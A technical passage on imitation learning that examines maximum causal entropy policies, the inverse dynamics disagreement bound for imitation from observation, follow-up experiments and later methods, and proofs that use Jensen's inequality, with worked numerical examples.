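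The weights are harder to interpret than the fit. With "reaches G" as the only feature, its weight is log 2 = 0.693, which suggests that the expert likes reaching G. With both features, the weight on G is log(0.08/0.20) = −0.916, and the weight on $a_1$ is log 9 = 2.197. The weight on G becomes negative for the same expert because it now compares $a_2$ with $a_3$, and the expert chooses $a_2$ less often. Unlike the divergence, which depends only on the policy, a reward weight depends on which other features are included.

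In principle, one could use a feature for every combination of state, action and time step. The fitted policy would then equal the expert's in every state the expert reaches. But the expert's total for each feature would have to be estimated from demonstrations, and many totals would be estimated from very few.

### The fitted policy has the smallest worst-case log loss

The learner picks the policy with the highest entropy among those that match, even if lower entropy means a smaller divergence, because matching alone doesn't identify the expert's policy. Choosing a less random policy without further evidence would be a guess.

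The log loss of a learner is the average surprise of the expert's actions to someone who predicts them with the learner's policy:

$$L(E,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

It equals $H(E) + \mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi)$. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of all possible experts with the observed feature totals, acting in the same environment. The theorem is that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the largest loss that any of them could cause:

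$$\min_\pi\,\max_{E'\in\mathcal{E}}\, L(E',\pi) = H(\pi^*), \quad\text{and } \pi^* \text{ attains the minimum}.$$

The proof uses the cancellation from step 2 once more. With an entropy weight of 1, averaging $-\log\pi^*$ along the trajectories of any expert $E'$ in the set gives

$$L(E',\pi^*) = \bar V_0 - \theta\cdot F(E').$$

The right-hand side depends on the expert only through the feature totals, which are the same for every expert in the set, so the loss is the same for all of them too. The set includes $\pi^*$, whose loss under its own predictions is $H(\pi^*)$, so every expert in the set has loss $H(\pi^*)$.

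Now take any other learner $\pi$. The expert could be $\pi^*$, and in that case the loss would be

$$L(\pi^*,\pi) = H(\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \ge H(\pi^*).$$

The worst case for $\pi$ is at least this bad, so no learner can improve on $\pi^*$, and only a learner with the same trajectory distribution can equal it.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, give this argument for ordinary probability distributions. They call a prediction with the same expected loss against every candidate an "equalizer rule", and trace the result to work by Topsøe in 1979. Ziebart and colleagues extended the argument to actions that an agent chooses one at a time as it learns new information. Their 2010 paper omits the minus sign from the theorem, stating it as a minimum over predictors of the largest expected $\log P$.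 Read literally, this would make the best predictor the one that gives the expert's actions as little probability as possible. The omission is plainly a misprint, since the text describes the quantity as a log loss. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, include the minus sign when they apply the same principle to the reverse problem, in which the policy is known and the dynamics are not.

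In the example, the fitted policy has the same loss, 0.8 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.055, for every expert that reaches G 80% of the time. A learner that guessed (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) would have a lower loss, 0.760, if the expert played that policy. But its loss would be 2.167 if the expert played (0.08, 0.72, 0.20), and 2.342 if the expert never used $a_1$.

The guarantee applies to log loss. The divergence, $H(\pi^*) - H(E')$, still varies between experts and is largest for the least random expert in the set. Grünwald and Dawid treat minimising the worst-case divergence as a separate game, whose solution need not be the policy with the highest entropy. They also warn that minimax reasoning has its own difficulties and decline to argue for or against it. A real expert doesn't deliberately choose the behaviour that is hardest to predict, so a learner with reliable knowledge of the expert's habits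 can do better than $\pi^*$, most simply by adding those habits to the features.

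## Bounding the divergence by negative entropy when the expert's actions are not observed

In imitation from observation, the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions. This setting is appealing because videos of people are plentiful, while recordings of the forces they apply are rare. Yang and colleagues asked how much a learner loses by not seeing the actions, and derived an exact expression for the loss and an upper bound on it. Unlike the bound for a fitted maximum causal entropy policy, which grows with the policy's entropy, this one shrinks as entropy increases, so it seems to be a reason to make a learner more random.

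They start from two adversarial methods. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, matches the learner's state-action pairs to the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) introduced a variant, GAIfO, that instead matches transitions, which are pairs of successive states $(s,s')$. Matching single states would be too weak. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of an expert that moves clockwise round a circle and a learner that moves anticlockwise. The two visit each state equally often, and only their transitions differ. However, matching transitions cannot distinguish two actions that have the same effect.

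### Inverse dynamics disagreement

The share of time that the learner spends moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Someone who sees such a transition and knows the learner's policy can work out how likely each action was:

$$\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s') = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

This is the learner's inverse dynamics. Despite the name, it depends on the policy as well as the environment. In the three-action example, given a transition to G, the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 0.9 and 0.1 for the expert, and 0.5 each for the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

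The inverse dynamics disagreement is the reverse KL between these two guesses, averaged over the transitions that the learner makes:

$$D = \sum_{s,a,s'}\rho_\pi(s,a,s')\log\frac{\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')}{\rho_E(a \mid s,s')}.$$

Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues says that $D$ is exactly what GAIfO leaves out. The proof factorises the joint occupancy in two ways:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a,s') = \rho_\pi(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a) = \rho_\pi(s,s')\,\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s').$$

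Now take the reverse KL between the learner's joint occupancy and the expert's. Under the first factorisation, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ appear in both and cancel, which leaves the divergence between state-action pairs. Under the second, the logarithm splits into the divergence between transitions and $D$. Both results describe the same quantity, so

$$D = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big).$$

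This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it is an equality. The uniform policy in the example has a reverse KL of 0.3893 on state-action pairs. Of this, 0.0487 comes from reaching G too rarely and 0.3406 from dividing its visits to G evenly.

The cancellation holds only if the learner and the expert have the same dynamics. If a robot imitates a person, the joint divergence has an extra term for the difference between their dynamics, and that term is infinite if the robot can make a move that the person cannot.

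If only one action can produce each transition, both inverse dynamics give that action probability one, so $D$ is zero and matching transitions is as good as matching state-action pairs. The example would meet this condition if $a_2$ led to its own end state. It does not, and the experts (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.08, 0.72, 0.20) produce identical records, so no algorithm can tell them apart from states alone, however many records it has.

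### The upper bound and its constant

The learner cannot compute $D$ because it depends on the expert's unobserved actions. Yang and colleagues therefore bound $D$ by a quantity the learner can compute. The derivation has three steps.

1. The divergence between transitions is never negative, so removing it from Theorem 1 can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$D \le \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

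2. Write out the remaining divergence as an entropy and a cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) = -H(s,a) + \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\big[-\log\rho_E(s,a)\big].$$

3. The cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who expects the expert's state-action pairs and sees the learner's. Replace it by the largest value that any policy $\pi'$ could give it:

$$D \le -H(s,a) + C, \qquad C = \sup_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi'}(s,a)\big[-\log\rho_E(s,a)\big].$$

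This is Theorem 2. Yang and colleagues state it for a learner that has minimised the divergence between its transitions and the expert's, and their proof sets that divergence to zero. Step 1 shows that this condition is unnecessary, since the inequality still holds, with more slack, when the transitions don't match.

Step 3 is a problem because it replaces the cross-entropy with its maximum. The cross-entropy is the only term in the bound that uses the expert's behavior to distinguish between learners, so replacing it discards that information.

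The constant may also be infinite. $C$ can be as large as $-\log$ of the expert's smallest state-action occupancy, if some policy spends all its time on that state-action pair. $C$ is therefore infinite if the expert never takes an action that the learner could take, as with every deterministic expert that could have acted otherwise. An expert that chooses torques from a normal distribution gives every torque a positive density, but the density falls towards zero in the tails, so $C$ is infinite unless the torques have a limit. The theorem is still true in these cases, but it gives no finite bound on the disagreement. Yang and colleagues leave the constant out of their objective because the policy cannot affect it, which is fine for optimisation but makes it easy to forget that the bound may be infinite.

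### The bound is lowest for the wrong learner

In the example, the expert's least likely action is $a_2$, with probability 0.08. A policy can choose it every time, so the constant is $-\log 0.08 = 2.526$. The learners below all reach G 80% of the time, so their transitions match the expert's exactly, and their disagreement equals their reverse KL on state-action pairs.

| Learner's policy ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$) | Occupancy entropy | Upper bound | True reverse KL |
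|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) | 0.760 | 1.765 | 0 |
| Never $a_2$ (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0.500 | 2.025 | 0.084 |
| Even split (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 1.055 | 1.471 | 0.409 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ exchanged (0.08, 0.72, 0.20) | 0.760 | 1.765 | 1.406 |
| Never $a_1$ (0, 0.80, 0.20) | 0.500 | 2.025 | 1.842 |

Every row satisfies the inequality, but the bound is lowest for the even split. If a learner started as a copy of the expert and minimised the bound while keeping its transitions matched, it would end at the even split. Its bound would fall from 1.765 to 1.471, while its divergence would rise from 0 to 0.409. The learner that never plays $a_2$ is much closer to the expert than the even split is, but its bound is the highest in the table, tied with that of the learner furthest from the expert.

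If the maximum in step 3 runs only over policies that match the transitions, the largest cross-entropy is 0.8 × 2.526 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 2.342. Every bound in the table then falls by 0.183, and the last row becomes exact. This better constant still doesn't help, because the order of the rows is the same for any constant.

It is worth asking which part of the occupancy entropy a learner can still raise once its transitions match. Summing $\rho_\pi(s,s')$ over $s'$ gives the state occupancy, so matched transitions fix the state entropy at the expert's value. In a deterministic environment the next state adds nothing to a state-action pair, and hence

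$$H(s,a) = H(s,s') + H(a \mid s,s').$$

The first term on the right is also fixed, so only $H(a \mid s,s')$ can still change. This is the randomness among actions with the same effect, the part of the expert's behaviour that the records don't show. Before the transitions match, extra state entropy can lower the bound by spreading the learner over more states, whether or not the expert visits them.

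### When an even spread is a sensible default

The even split is still a reasonable guess. It is the fitted maximum causal entropy policy when the features are the transition frequencies, so it has the smallest worst-case log loss over all experts that could have produced the records. But Theorem 2 is about reverse KL, for which the same argument fails. The learner must use at least one of the two actions at G, and the expert may never use that action, so the worst-case reverse KL is infinite for every learner.

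The argument holds again if there is a limit on how extreme the expert can be. Suppose we know that the expert takes each of the two actions on at least a tenth of its visits to G. The even split then has a worst-case divergence of 0.409, and no other split does as well, because leaning towards one action increases the divergence from an expert that leans the other way. A learner with a nine-to-one split would have a divergence of zero if the expert had the same split and 1.406 if the expert had the reverse. Such a limit is also what keeps $C$ finite in this example, so the bound is informative in the same circumstances in which spreading has a worst-case justification.

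The default is poor if equivalent actions take different amounts of effort. A person can hold an arm still with the muscles relaxed or with opposing muscles tensed, and the two look nearly the same on camera. Most people relax, but a learner that spread its probability over all muscle patterns that keep the arm still would spend most of its time tensing. A small penalty on effort would probably bring the learner closer to the person's behavior than an entropy bonus would.

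### Estimating state entropy from mutual information

Yang and colleagues turned the bound into an algorithm by adding its two entropies to the GAIfO objective, each with its own weight. The learner minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) - \lambda_p H(a \mid s) - \lambda_s I(s;(s',a)),$$

where the last term stands in for the state entropy $H(s)$. Causal entropy is easy to estimate, because the learner knows its own action probabilities. State entropy is harder, because nobody has a formula for how often a policy visits each state. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$, and so

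$$H(s) = I(s;(s',a)) + H(s \mid s',a).$$

If the next state and the action together determine the previous state, the last term is zero and mutual information equals state entropy.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a neural network to tell genuine records $(s,a,s')$ from shuffled ones, in which $s$ comes from a different moment. How well it succeeds gives a lower estimate of the mutual information.
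3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's transitions from the expert's.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning. Each transition costs more the more confidently the discriminator attributes it to the learner, and the two entropy terms reduce the cost.

(A discriminator of this kind estimates a Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which Yang and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 2 under a further assumption.)

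The method is model-free, meaning that it never has to learn the dynamics, but it does assume that $(s',a)$ determines $s$. In a footnote, Yang and colleagues infer this from the fact that $(s,a)$ determines $s'$ in their tasks. That doesn't follow. Suppose an agent starts in the left cell of a two-cell corridor with a wall at the right-hand end, and steps right twice. The first step takes it to the right cell, and the second leaves it there, against the wall. It takes one step from each cell, so its state entropy is log 2 = 0.693. But both steps have the same action and the same next cell, so the mutual information between $s$ and $(s',a)$ is zero. Yang and colleagues' own gridworld has walls, and a physical robot loses information in a similar way when a joint hits its stop.

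With discrete states, this mistake loosens the bound but keeps it valid, because mutual information is never greater than state entropy. It also changes the incentive, since the learner now gets credit only for states that it could reconstruct afterwards.

Continuous states have the opposite problem. If $(s',a)$ determines a continuous $s$, the mutual information is infinite, and any finite estimate depends on the network and the number of samples as much as on the policy. Yang and colleagues reply that computers store numbers to a finite precision, which makes everything discrete. The mutual information is then finite, but rounding can map two different states to the same next state.

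The weights also depart from the theorem, which gives both entropies a weight of 1. The main experiments used 0.01 for causal entropy and 0.1 for the mutual information. For discrete states and actions, smaller weights still give an upper bound, though a looser one, because neither entropy can be negative.

### The experiments of 2019

Yang and colleagues first tested the method in a small maze where each of the four moves came in several versions with identical effects. Reaching the target earned 100 points. Using the original version of a move lost 1 point, and using a duplicate lost 5. The expert was a policy trained on these rewards, which were not given to the imitators. The average scores were as follows.

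| Versions of each move | GAIL (sees actions) | GAIfO | GAIfO with entropy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 49.0 |

The first two columns fit Theorem 1 well. With one version of each move, the transitions reveal the actions and GAIfO does as well as GAIL. The gap between them then grows with the number of duplicates. In a separate calculation, Yang and colleagues compared a uniform policy with randomly drawn experts and found that the average disagreement also grew with the number of equivalent actions. (By their formula it levels off, and can never exceed 0.5 nats.)

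The last column is harder to explain by the bound. A learner that observes only states cannot tell which version of a move has the lowest penalty, since all versions have the same effect. Apart from luck, it will pick that version one time in $n$, with or without an entropy bonus. The scores in the first row imply roughly 13 steps a run. At that length, a learner that chose evenly among the versions would score about 61, 48 and 40 in the other three rows. The entropy terms cannot have improved on those scores by bringing the learner's choice of version closer to the expert's. Shorter or more reliable routes to the target could account for the gain, as could chance, because the scores varied considerably from run to run.

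Yang and colleagues then tested the methods on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "ant" walk. They ran each method with at least five random seeds and averaged the returns, or total rewards, over 50 trials.

| Task | GAIfO | GAIfO with entropy terms | GAIL (sees actions) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 197.5 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
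| Pendulum | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DoublePendulum | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

The entropy terms clearly helped on the harder tasks, but on Ant the learner still had about half of GAIL's return. Comparing GAIL with GAIfO does not isolate the effect of observing actions, because the published settings also gave GAIL an entropy weight of 0.01, while GAIfO had no entropy term.

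On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Yang and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. With the mutual-information weight at 0.01, the return was 4,883 without causal entropy and between 5,343 and 5,526 with it, and showed no clear trend as the causal-entropy weight rose from 0.0005 to 0.01. With the causal-entropy weight at 0.001, the return rose steadily from 4,658 to 5,540 as the mutual-information weight rose from 0 to 0.1. Each term alone improved on GAIfO, and using both raised the return further.

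All these experiments measured return, not the divergence from the expert or the disagreement that the entropy terms are supposed to reduce. Return can be completely unrelated to either. If reaching G were worth one point in the three-action example, every learner in the table of bounds would score 0.8, including both the perfect copy and the one that never plays $a_1$. The state-entropy result is especially hard to credit to the bound, since matching the expert's transitions fixes the state entropy. Entropy bonuses are often used to help exploration in reinforcement learning, and a learner that visits more states while it is still searching may find the expert's transitions sooner.

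### Whether robots have several actions for one movement

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that for ordinary robots the disagreement is close to zero to begin with. Let $q$ be the positions of a robot's joints, $\dot q$ their velocities and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. The forces $u$ that the motors apply satisfy

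$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = u,$$

where $M$ describes the robot's inertia, $C$ here describes the forces that arise from its motion, and $G$ describes gravity. A state consists of positions and velocities. If two successive states are a short time $\Delta$ apart, the acceleration between them is roughly the change in velocity divided by $\Delta$. Putting it into the equation gives $u$. Two different sets of forces cannot produce the same transition, because $M$ is invertible, and so each transition has (almost) one action.

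This requirement is the same as the one in the corollary of Yang and colleagues, although Cheng and colleagues present it as weaker. They do add a reason to think that robots meet it, but the reason holds only if the action is the vector of joint forces. Otherwise, different actions can produce the same forces, as when a motor caps every command above its maximum or a body has more muscles than joints.

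They extend the result to environments with a little randomness, in which a narrow range of actions could have produced a given transition. If both policies are smooth enough to be nearly constant over that range, they cancel out of the inverse dynamics and the disagreement is again near zero. The range therefore has to be narrow compared with the spread of the policies, which rules out a deterministic expert. For example, if the expert always applies a force of 1, the learner always applies 1.001, and noise lets both forces produce the same transition, the disagreement is infinite even though an observer could not see a difference.

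Cheng and colleagues found that GAIfO did about as well as GAIL. GAIfO averaged 3,252 on Hopper and GAIL 3,230, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured 1,021 and 3,250. Cheng and colleagues' averages were 3,382 and 3,270 on HalfCheetah, and 4,897 and 4,765 on a simulated humanoid. Neither method had a policy entropy bonus, so the gap between them can close without one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to implementation, above all to whether the inputs of the policy and value networks are normalised. Without normalisation both methods got worse, and GAIfO fell far behind GAIL on one walking task.

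The evidence is limited because Cheng and colleagues did not test Ant, where the earlier gap was widest, and used only deterministic tasks, which could not test the result about randomness. Both methods also reached only about two thirds of the expert's return on HalfCheetah. Still, the theory and the returns both suggest that on robots driven by joint torques there is little disagreement for an entropy term to remove, and that Yang and colleagues' gains there probably came from better training.

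### What recent methods do about the missing actions

Later work cites the objective of Yang and colleagues more often than it uses it. Burnwal and colleagues group it with adversarial methods that match transitions, and list no official implementation. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) and *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) replaced the entropy term with a model that predicts the expert's actions from its transitions. This guides the learner more directly than entropy does. But if the model is trained on the learner's own experience, then for actions with identical effects it can only reproduce the learner's own action frequencies, so if the learner splits its visits to G evenly between such actions, the model will predict the same split for the expert.

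Many methods from 2026 also use a few demonstrations that include actions. They first infer a "latent action", a code for whatever changed between each pair of video frames, and train a policy to predict it. They then use the labelled demonstrations to train a decoder that turns the codes into motor commands. Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, learned the codes, the policy and the decoder together on ten long tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Each task had 50 demonstrations, of which as few as five included actions. With five, their method raised the success rate of one existing system from 31% to 54% and that of another from 19% to 59%.

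A few action labels provide information that no amount of video can. In the three-action example, five labelled visits to G would show a majority for $a_1$ with a probability of 99%. The latent code comes from the transition, so two actions with the same effect get the same code, and the decoder has to choose between them. Hsu and Stone train their decoder to minimise squared error. For a redundant robot, this means averaging the labelled actions, and the average of two good actions may not be a good action. *CLAW* (2026) instead uses the action from the nearest labelled example. A related problem can arise one step earlier, when a policy has several reasonable codes to choose from. Lyu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *LAFP*, observe that behavioural cloning tends to merge these codes into one, and report an 8.2% improvement in average success from a generative method that keeps them separate.

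Other methods still use only the expert's states. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) learns from the structure of the transitions instead of using supervised learning to guess the expert's actions. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, reward a learner for staying close to the expert's states, which approximately minimises the cross-entropy between the learner's states and the expert's. This cross-entropy is the state-only counterpart of the term that Theorem 2 replaces with a constant, and they can keep it because the expert's states are observed. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) does not assume shared dynamics. It estimates from the robot's own experience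 which of the demonstrator's transitions the robot can perform, and gives less weight to the rest.

*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated humanoid with 152 muscles, where the actions really are redundant. The method compares short stretches of the learner's movement with stretches of the expert's and sends the mismatch back through a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in each muscle would change the movement. It came close to the expert's return, while GAIfO and the other methods that lacked the simulator's derivatives remained far below. The method does not reveal which muscle patterns the expert used, and the experiments again measured return. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm includes an entropy bonus, but its purpose is to encourage exploration and keep training stable.

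## Checking the steps that use Jensen's inequality

For reverse KL, the derivation of Theorem 2 needed Jensen's inequality only to show that a KL divergence is never negative. In their Jensen–Shannon version of the theorem, Yang and colleagues justify the central step by Jensen's inequality. That step actually uses something weaker, and the resulting bound is true but uninformative. Repairing it requires some of the same tools as four valid uses of the inequality, which also support results about causal entropy and occupancies.

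### Non-negative divergences and the terms that proofs drop

KL is one of a family called f-divergences. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the f-divergence between $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_f(p,q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The average of $p/q$ under $q$ is 1, so Jensen's inequality gives $D_f \ge f(1) = 0$. Dragomir (2009) notes that if $f$ is strictly convex, equality holds only when $p = q$. Choosing $f(x) = x\log x$ gives KL, and other choices give reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon.

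Many proofs of upper bounds split a divergence exactly with the chain rule and then drop a term that cannot be negative. The slack equals the dropped term, so it helps to work out what that term measures.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* has a proof of this kind for a learner that knows how often the expert moves from each state to each next state and guesses the actions with a trained inverse dynamics model. The forward KL of the resulting policy is at most the forward KL of the guesses, averaged over the expert's transitions. The proof discards a term that compares the real dynamics with the dynamics implied by the guesses.

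In the three-action example, suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 each to $a_1$ and $a_2$ for a move to G. The policy is then (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), both sides of the inequality are 0.294, and the discarded term is zero. If the model assigns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), even though $a_3$ cannot lead to G, the policy becomes (0.40, 0.24, 0.36). Its divergence is 0.218, and the bound in that 2026 paper is 0.335. The slack of 0.118 comes entirely from the probability assigned to $a_3$.

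### Causal entropy is concave in the occupancy measure

Fitting a maximum causal entropy policy is a convex problem in the occupancy measure because causal entropy is concave in it. Ho and Ermon prove this with the log-sum inequality, which is Jensen's inequality for the convex function $x\log x$. For non-negative numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $v_i$,

$$\sum_i u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\log\frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

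with equality when all the ratios $u_i/v_i$ are the same.

Take two occupancy measures $\rho$ and $\rho'$ and mix them in shares $w$ and $1-w$. For one state and action, set

$$u_1 = w\rho(s,a),\quad u_2 = (1-w)\rho'(s,a),\quad v_1 = w\rho(s),\quad v_2 = (1-w)\rho'(s).$$

The ratios $u_i/v_i$ are then the two policies' action probabilities, up to factors that cancel. Reversing the sign of the inequality and summing over all states and actions gives

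$$H\big(w\rho + (1-w)\rho'\big) \;\ge\; wH(\rho) + (1-w)H(\rho'),$$

where $H(\rho)$ is the causal entropy of the policy with occupancy $\rho$. In the example, mixing the expert equally with the policy that exchanges $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The causal entropy rises from 0.760 to 1.055. The gain of 0.294 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies, because with a single state that divergence is, by definition, the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy.

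With several states, mixing occupancies is different from averaging the policies state by state. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a state and always goes left there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always goes right. Mixing their occupancies equally gives a policy that goes left in that state 90% of the time. Averaging the policies state by state gives one that goes left half the time, and the theorem does not cover this kind of average.

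Feature totals and the balance equation are linear in the occupancy, so the candidates form a convex set, and every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is global. The concavity is also strict, which makes the fitted occupancy unique. Equality in the log-sum inequality requires the two policies to agree in every state that both visit. Since both start from the same distribution, they agree at the first step, reach the same states at the second, and so on, so their occupancies are identical. This argument would fail without the balance equation, because causal entropy changes linearly between two distributions with the same action probabilities but different state shares.

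Ho and Ermon use the strict concavity of causal entropy to analyze the case where the learner must match every entry of the expert's occupancy. Only one occupancy satisfies that constraint, so the entropy term doesn't affect which one is selected, but it still matters for recovering a policy from a reward. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere would solve the inverse problem, and every policy would be optimal for that reward. With the entropy term, each reward has exactly one optimal occupancy, and for the reward that solves the problem, that occupancy is the expert's.

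### From trajectory KL to occupancy KL

The guarantee for a fitted policy concerns trajectories, while most adversarial methods compare occupancies. To pass from one to the other, apply the log-sum inequality to several pairs of distributions at once, with $u_i = w_iP_i(x)$ and $v_i = w_iQ_i(x)$. Summing over $x$ shows that KL is jointly convex:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_i w_iP_i\,\Big\|\,\sum_i w_iQ_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i).$$

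Equality holds if, at each outcome, the ratio $P_i/Q_i$ is the same for every $i$. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) lists this as a standard lemma, together with the fact that discarding variables cannot increase a KL divergence.

An occupancy is a mixture of the distributions $d_t$ over states and actions at each step, so the two lemmas give

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}(d_t^E\,\|\,d_t^\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi).$$

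The first inequality follows from the joint convexity of the divergence. The second holds because $d_t$ keeps only one step of the trajectory, so each divergence in the average is at most the divergence between whole trajectories.

Suppose there is one state and two steps. The expert goes left with probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, while the learner goes left with probability 0.5 at both. The KL divergence is 0.368 at each step, so the trajectory KL is 0.736. But both agents go left half the time overall, so the occupancy KL is zero. A trajectory guarantee therefore carries over to occupancies, but the converse need not hold. Including the time step in the state turns the first inequality into an equality, because different steps are no longer averaged together.

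The second inequality is looser than it has to be, since what an agent does at step $k$ cannot affect earlier steps. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the KL between the expert's and the learner's actions at step $k$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The divergence at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_0 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, and averaging these sums gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi) \le \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac kT\Big)\varepsilon_k \qquad\text{or, with discounting,}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi) \le \sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\varepsilon_k.$$

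With 100 steps and $\varepsilon_k = 0.01$ at each, the trajectory KL is 1 and the finite-horizon bound is 0.505.

For a policy fitted with discounted features, the entropy gap equals the discounted sum on the right-hand side, so it bounds the occupancy KL. The gap is a discounted total over time, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a gap of 0.01 nats per step gives a bound of 1 nat, even though the occupancies are normalized to sum to one. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) applies the same steps in the same order (convexity, data processing, the chain rule) in a proof about transferring a learner between visual domains.

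The averages must be taken over the states visited by the first policy in the KL, which may differ from the states in the training data. This problem arises in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), where a learner imitates only an agent's successful trajectories. The training error is averaged over the states in those trajectories, whereas the trajectory KL is averaged over the states that the target policy would visit if it acted alone. The proof accounts for this difference with a factor equal to the largest ratio between the two state distributions, so the bound is weak if that ratio is large.

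*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* proves that the trajectory divergence is at least as large as the occupancy divergence for every f-divergence, including reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Comparing occupancies is weaker but more practical because it needs less data, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

### A lower bound on state entropy

Entropy is concave, so the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. Applied to the states that a policy visits at different times, this gives

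$$H(s) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tH(s_t),$$

where $H(s_t)$ is the entropy of the state at step $t$. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, use this step to bound occupancy entropy from below. The direction is the right one for a reverse KL objective, which contains $-H(s,a)$: a lower bound on the entropy becomes an upper bound on the divergence.

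They then split the entropy of each state into the part that the previous state leaves open and the part that it reveals:

$$H(s_t) = H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) + I(s_t;s_{t-1}).$$

If the environment is deterministic and only one action can produce each transition, the next state and the action determine each other once the current state is known. The first term is then the entropy of the action. Adding the policy's own entropy gives, for normalised occupancies,

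$$H(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\Big[H(s_0) + (1+\gamma)H(\pi) + \sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^tI(s_t;s_{t-1})\Big].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the total discounted causal entropy, and it counts almost twice because random actions also spread out the next states. Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the mutual information using a critic, a predetermined function of two successive states.

This part of the argument requires one action per transition, but that condition also makes the inverse dynamics disagreement zero. The argument is therefore unavailable when Theorem 2 has a nonzero disagreement to bound. For discrete states, Kim and colleagues fall back on the simpler bound $H(s,a) \ge H(a \mid s)$. Their objective compares state-action pairs and keeps the expert's log-density, so it does not require a disagreement to remove.

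The slack in the Jensen step is the mutual information between the state and the time step, which measures how much knowing the time step reduces uncertainty about the state. It is zero if the distribution over states never changes, and *Imitation with Neural Density Models* notes that the bound tightens as the agent settles into a stationary pattern. The slack is largest for an agent that moves on a fixed schedule. An agent that walks once round a ring of ten states follows such a schedule, and its state has zero entropy at each step. The finite-horizon version of the bound is therefore zero, while the true state entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.303.

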